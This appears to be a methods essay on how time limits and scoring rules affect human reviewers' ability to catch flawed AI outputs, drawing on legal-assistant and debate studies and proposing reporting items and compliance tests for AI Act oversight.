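The study also shows why the start of the clock matters. It ran in two waves, and people with the list did worse than the others in the first wave (72% against 74%) but not in the second (75% against 74%). Between waves, the researchers added a bonus for correct answers and told people they could stop early or go over 20 minutes. They also changed their advice on whether to start the timer before or after reading the question and guidelines, so the "20 minutes" covered different activities in the two waves. Nobody can tell which change mattered, or whether the difference was chance.

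### Ten minutes in the experiment, four in court

Worledge and colleagues tested their AI assistant for default judgments with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases and decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. A random half had the assistant, which recommended an answer for each requirement and linked it to quotes and tables in the file. The researchers gave everyone ten minutes per case, based on average times in a pilot.

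On the average requirement, students with the assistant were correct about 5 percentage points more often and finished 12.8 seconds (26%) faster. That works out to about 49 seconds per requirement without the assistant and 37 with it, or roughly 5.8 and 4.3 minutes for all seven. Most students probably had time to spare. With the assistant, they took about as long as the court's attorneys, who average four minutes.

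Worledge and colleagues also report how many flawed and sound cases the students rejected, so we can calculate d′ for each type of defect. Each arrow points from the result for students without the assistant to the result for students with it.

| A defect that should | Cases with it, out of 204 | Flawed cases rejected | Sound cases rejected | d′ | Standard error of the change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
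| Rule out a judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% | 1.5 → 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Reduce the sum | 18 | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% | 1.8 → 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Require a correction | 44 | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% | 1.6 → 2.1 | 0.4 |

Sensitivity was higher with the assistant for all three, but only the change in the middle row is close to twice its standard error. For the most serious defects, hits rose by one case out of 11. The standard errors are also probably too small, because each student judged several cases and some cases appeared more than once.

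The experiment provides good evidence that the assistant improves accuracy and saves time when people have ten minutes, but it can't show what either group would miss in four minutes. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a shorter limit might widen the gap in accuracy, because students without the assistant wouldn't have time to review the file properly. A shorter limit might also reduce the time saved, which would be zero if both groups used the whole limit.

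The students were also more inclined than the court to reject cases. Without the assistant, they rejected 18% of the cases that had no defect serious enough to rule out a judgment, whereas the court had granted every case in the audit. The students had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks.

When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, much like a patent rule under which an examiner who runs out of time has to grant. Parrish and colleagues instead counted unanswered questions as wrong in their debate study. Such rules can greatly affect the results. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the sound ones that she finishes, but runs out of time on a fifth of each kind. If unfinished outputs count as accepted, she is right about 64% of the flawed outputs and 84% of the sound ones, whereas if they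 count as wrong, she is right about 64% of both.

| Unfinished outputs count as | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Accepted | 64% | 16% | 1.35 | +0.32 |
| Wrong | 64% | 36% | 0.72 | 0 |

These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. Counting unfinished outputs as accepted makes sense if they would be released in practice. Worledge and colleagues don't say how many requirements the timer filled in, so we can't tell how much this affected their results.

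### How published studies handle time

The table compares these experiments with the debate study and a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which added a round of counter-arguments.

| Study | Time allowed | Time taken | Unfinished or unsure answers | Hits and false alarms | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
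| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds, plus 30 to answer | Medians of 54 to 69 seconds | Unanswered questions counted as wrong | None, as judges chose between two answers | Arguments and judgments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 5 minutes per judgment | Pilot medians of 56 to 117 seconds | Judges abstained on 7% to 26% | None, as judges chose between two answers | Original arguments, from the one-round study |
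| Recchia and colleagues, first study | At least 2 minutes per question on average | About 7 minutes | An even 50% counted as not correct | Accuracy charted by whether the AI was right | Analysis plan |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | About 20 minutes of research, flexible | Few went over 20 minutes when free to | An even 50% counted as half right | Accuracy charted by whether the AI was right | Analysis plan |
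| Worledge and colleagues | 10 minutes per case | About 5.8 minutes, or 4.3 with the assistant | Unfinished requirements counted as satisfied | Both, for each type of defect | Court files are public records |

None of these studies compared several time limits in its main experiment, so they provide little evidence about how time limits affect oversight. Hua and colleagues did compare three viewing times, but for pairs of faces. Wen and colleagues used only one limit per task.

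The times in the table also start at different moments. In the one-round study, judges could read the question and both answers for as long as they liked before starting the timer, so the median of 54 to 69 seconds does not include that reading time.

Abstentions can hide a change in criterion. In the two-round study, judges who read short extracts without arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. When the researchers increased the reward for abstaining when unsure, those figures fell to 63.3% and 13.7%. The judges had mainly become more selective about when to answer, but the drop in correct answers alone could be mistaken for worse judgment, and the drop in wrong answers alone for better judgment.

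Excluding people who answer quickly can hide the effect of time pressure. Carro and colleagues kept 507 of about 690 recruits after removing people who failed an attention check or finished unusually quickly. Such exclusions are common in online research, where some people click through for the money. In a study of time pressure, though, the pressure itself may cause people to answer without reading, and the exclusions would then remove the people it affected most.

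### What to report

Each item in this list prevents a particular confusion.

| Report | Otherwise readers may confuse |
|---|---|
| What counts as a flaw, who decided, and which version reviewers saw | Giving good final answers with catching the AI's errors |
| The number and share of flawed outputs, and what reviewers knew about it | The effect of rare flaws with the effect of the time limit |
| The type of time limit, and what happens when it expires | Choosing to accept with running out of time |
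| When the clock starts and stops | Loading and reading with weighing evidence |
| The median and quartiles of judgment time, for each limit and each of the four outcomes | The time allowed with the time used |
| The number of unfinished and "unsure" answers, for flawed and sound outputs | A change in criterion with a change in accuracy |
| Counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances under each limit | Reluctance to reject with poor detection |
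| Results for unaided people and for the AI alone, on the same outputs | Following a good AI with overseeing it |
| Everyone excluded, and how many of them for answering too fast or too slowly | Careful reviewers with good working conditions |
| Reviewers' experience, practice, pay and feedback | Learning or motivation with the effect of time |
| The analysis plan, its date and any departures from it | A prediction with a pattern found afterwards |

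Counts are better than percentages because they let readers calculate standard errors and choose their own correction for rates of 0 and 1. A public file with one row per judgment is best, because others can use it to fit a diffusion model. If privacy concerns prevent this, as they might for pension letters, the fund could publish the answers and times without the text.

Existing checklists cover some of these items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting how AI models perform in chemical and biological tests. When developers compare a model with people, it requires them to state how many people took part, their qualifications and recruitment, their results, and the test conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists further items, including a definition of correctness, the training of judges, a pilot, and a plan made before the test.

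These lists are for evaluations of AI models, in which people provide a score for comparison or grade the models' answers. An oversight study measures the people's own performance. A general entry on test conditions is not detailed enough for such a study, because the time limit, the clock and the treatment of unfinished answers can each change d′.

Recommending a list of details to report also doesn't guarantee that anyone will report them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently and left a few out of all three reports.

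Gaube and colleagues offer a template for a different purpose, which is to describe who oversees a system, with what authority and by what process. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. In their example for medical scans, they list the time available for reviewing AI outputs as part of the organisation of oversight. An auditor could learn from an entry such as "four minutes per case" how much time the organisation gives reviewers, but would need a test to learn what reviewers catch in that time.

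### Testing compliance with oversight rules

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how auditors might check whether an organisation meets Article 14 of the AI Act. The methods range from a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists or whether the overseer has had adequate training, to an experiment that measures whether overseers detect and correct errors.

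Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can tick every box and still have ineffective oversight. Experiments provide direct evidence but need time and specialist skills, and their results may not carry over to another setting. It's also unclear how often to repeat them, for example whether a system update or a change of staff requires a new one. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, perhaps by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

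Judgment time is a good candidate for an experiment because organisations can easily claim that reviewers have enough time, and the claim is hard to verify by inspection. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could justify theirs afterwards as the best possible. Setting a pass mark before the test would make such justifications harder. For example, the pension fund might require reviewers to reject at least 75% of flawed letters and no more than 20% of sound ones.

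If reviewers catch 80 of 100 flawed letters, the 95% interval for their hit rate runs from about 72% to 88%, so the fund can't be confident that they meet the 75% mark. At the same hit rate, it would need about 250 flawed letters to raise the lower end of the interval to 75%.

### Cost, artificial error rates and unrealistic times

The time needed for testing depends mostly on how long each judgment takes. At one minute per letter, 100 flawed and 100 sound letters take 3.3 hours. A court attorney would need 13 hours to judge the same number of files at four minutes each, and 47 hours at the 14.1 minutes that trained law students took. That is a lot for one person but manageable for a team of 20. An organisation like Ben's, which only needs to rule out a large loss, needs far fewer outputs. Small organisations may lack the expertise to build a test, but a company that sells the same AI system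 to many of them could build one for all its customers.

A harder objection to answer is that tests contain too many flaws, which probably makes reviewers readier to reject. Testing at the live rate would solve this, but if one letter in 20 is flawed, a test with 100 flawed letters would need 2,000 in total, or 33 hours at a minute each. Measuring d′ on an evenly split set and checking the criterion with a small number of errors seeded into live work would take less time. The finding by Caruso and colleagues that rarity mainly shifts c supports this approach. That finding is still an assumption for tasks such as reading letters, so the fund should compare the hit rates from the test set and live work as seeded errors accumulate.

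Judgment times in the test may also differ from those at work. Reviewers who know they are in a study may read more carefully, and they have no queue of other letters waiting. Including the usual working time among the time limits helps, but it doesn't recreate the queue. The fund can log judgment times in both settings and compare them for similar letters. If reviewers take a median of 90 seconds in the untimed test and 40 seconds at work, the untimed d′ probably overstates their everyday performance, and the result from a limit near 40 seconds is a better estimate.

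The most convincing check is a study in the workplace. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, long enough to see whether staff rely on the assistant more or less as they get used to it.
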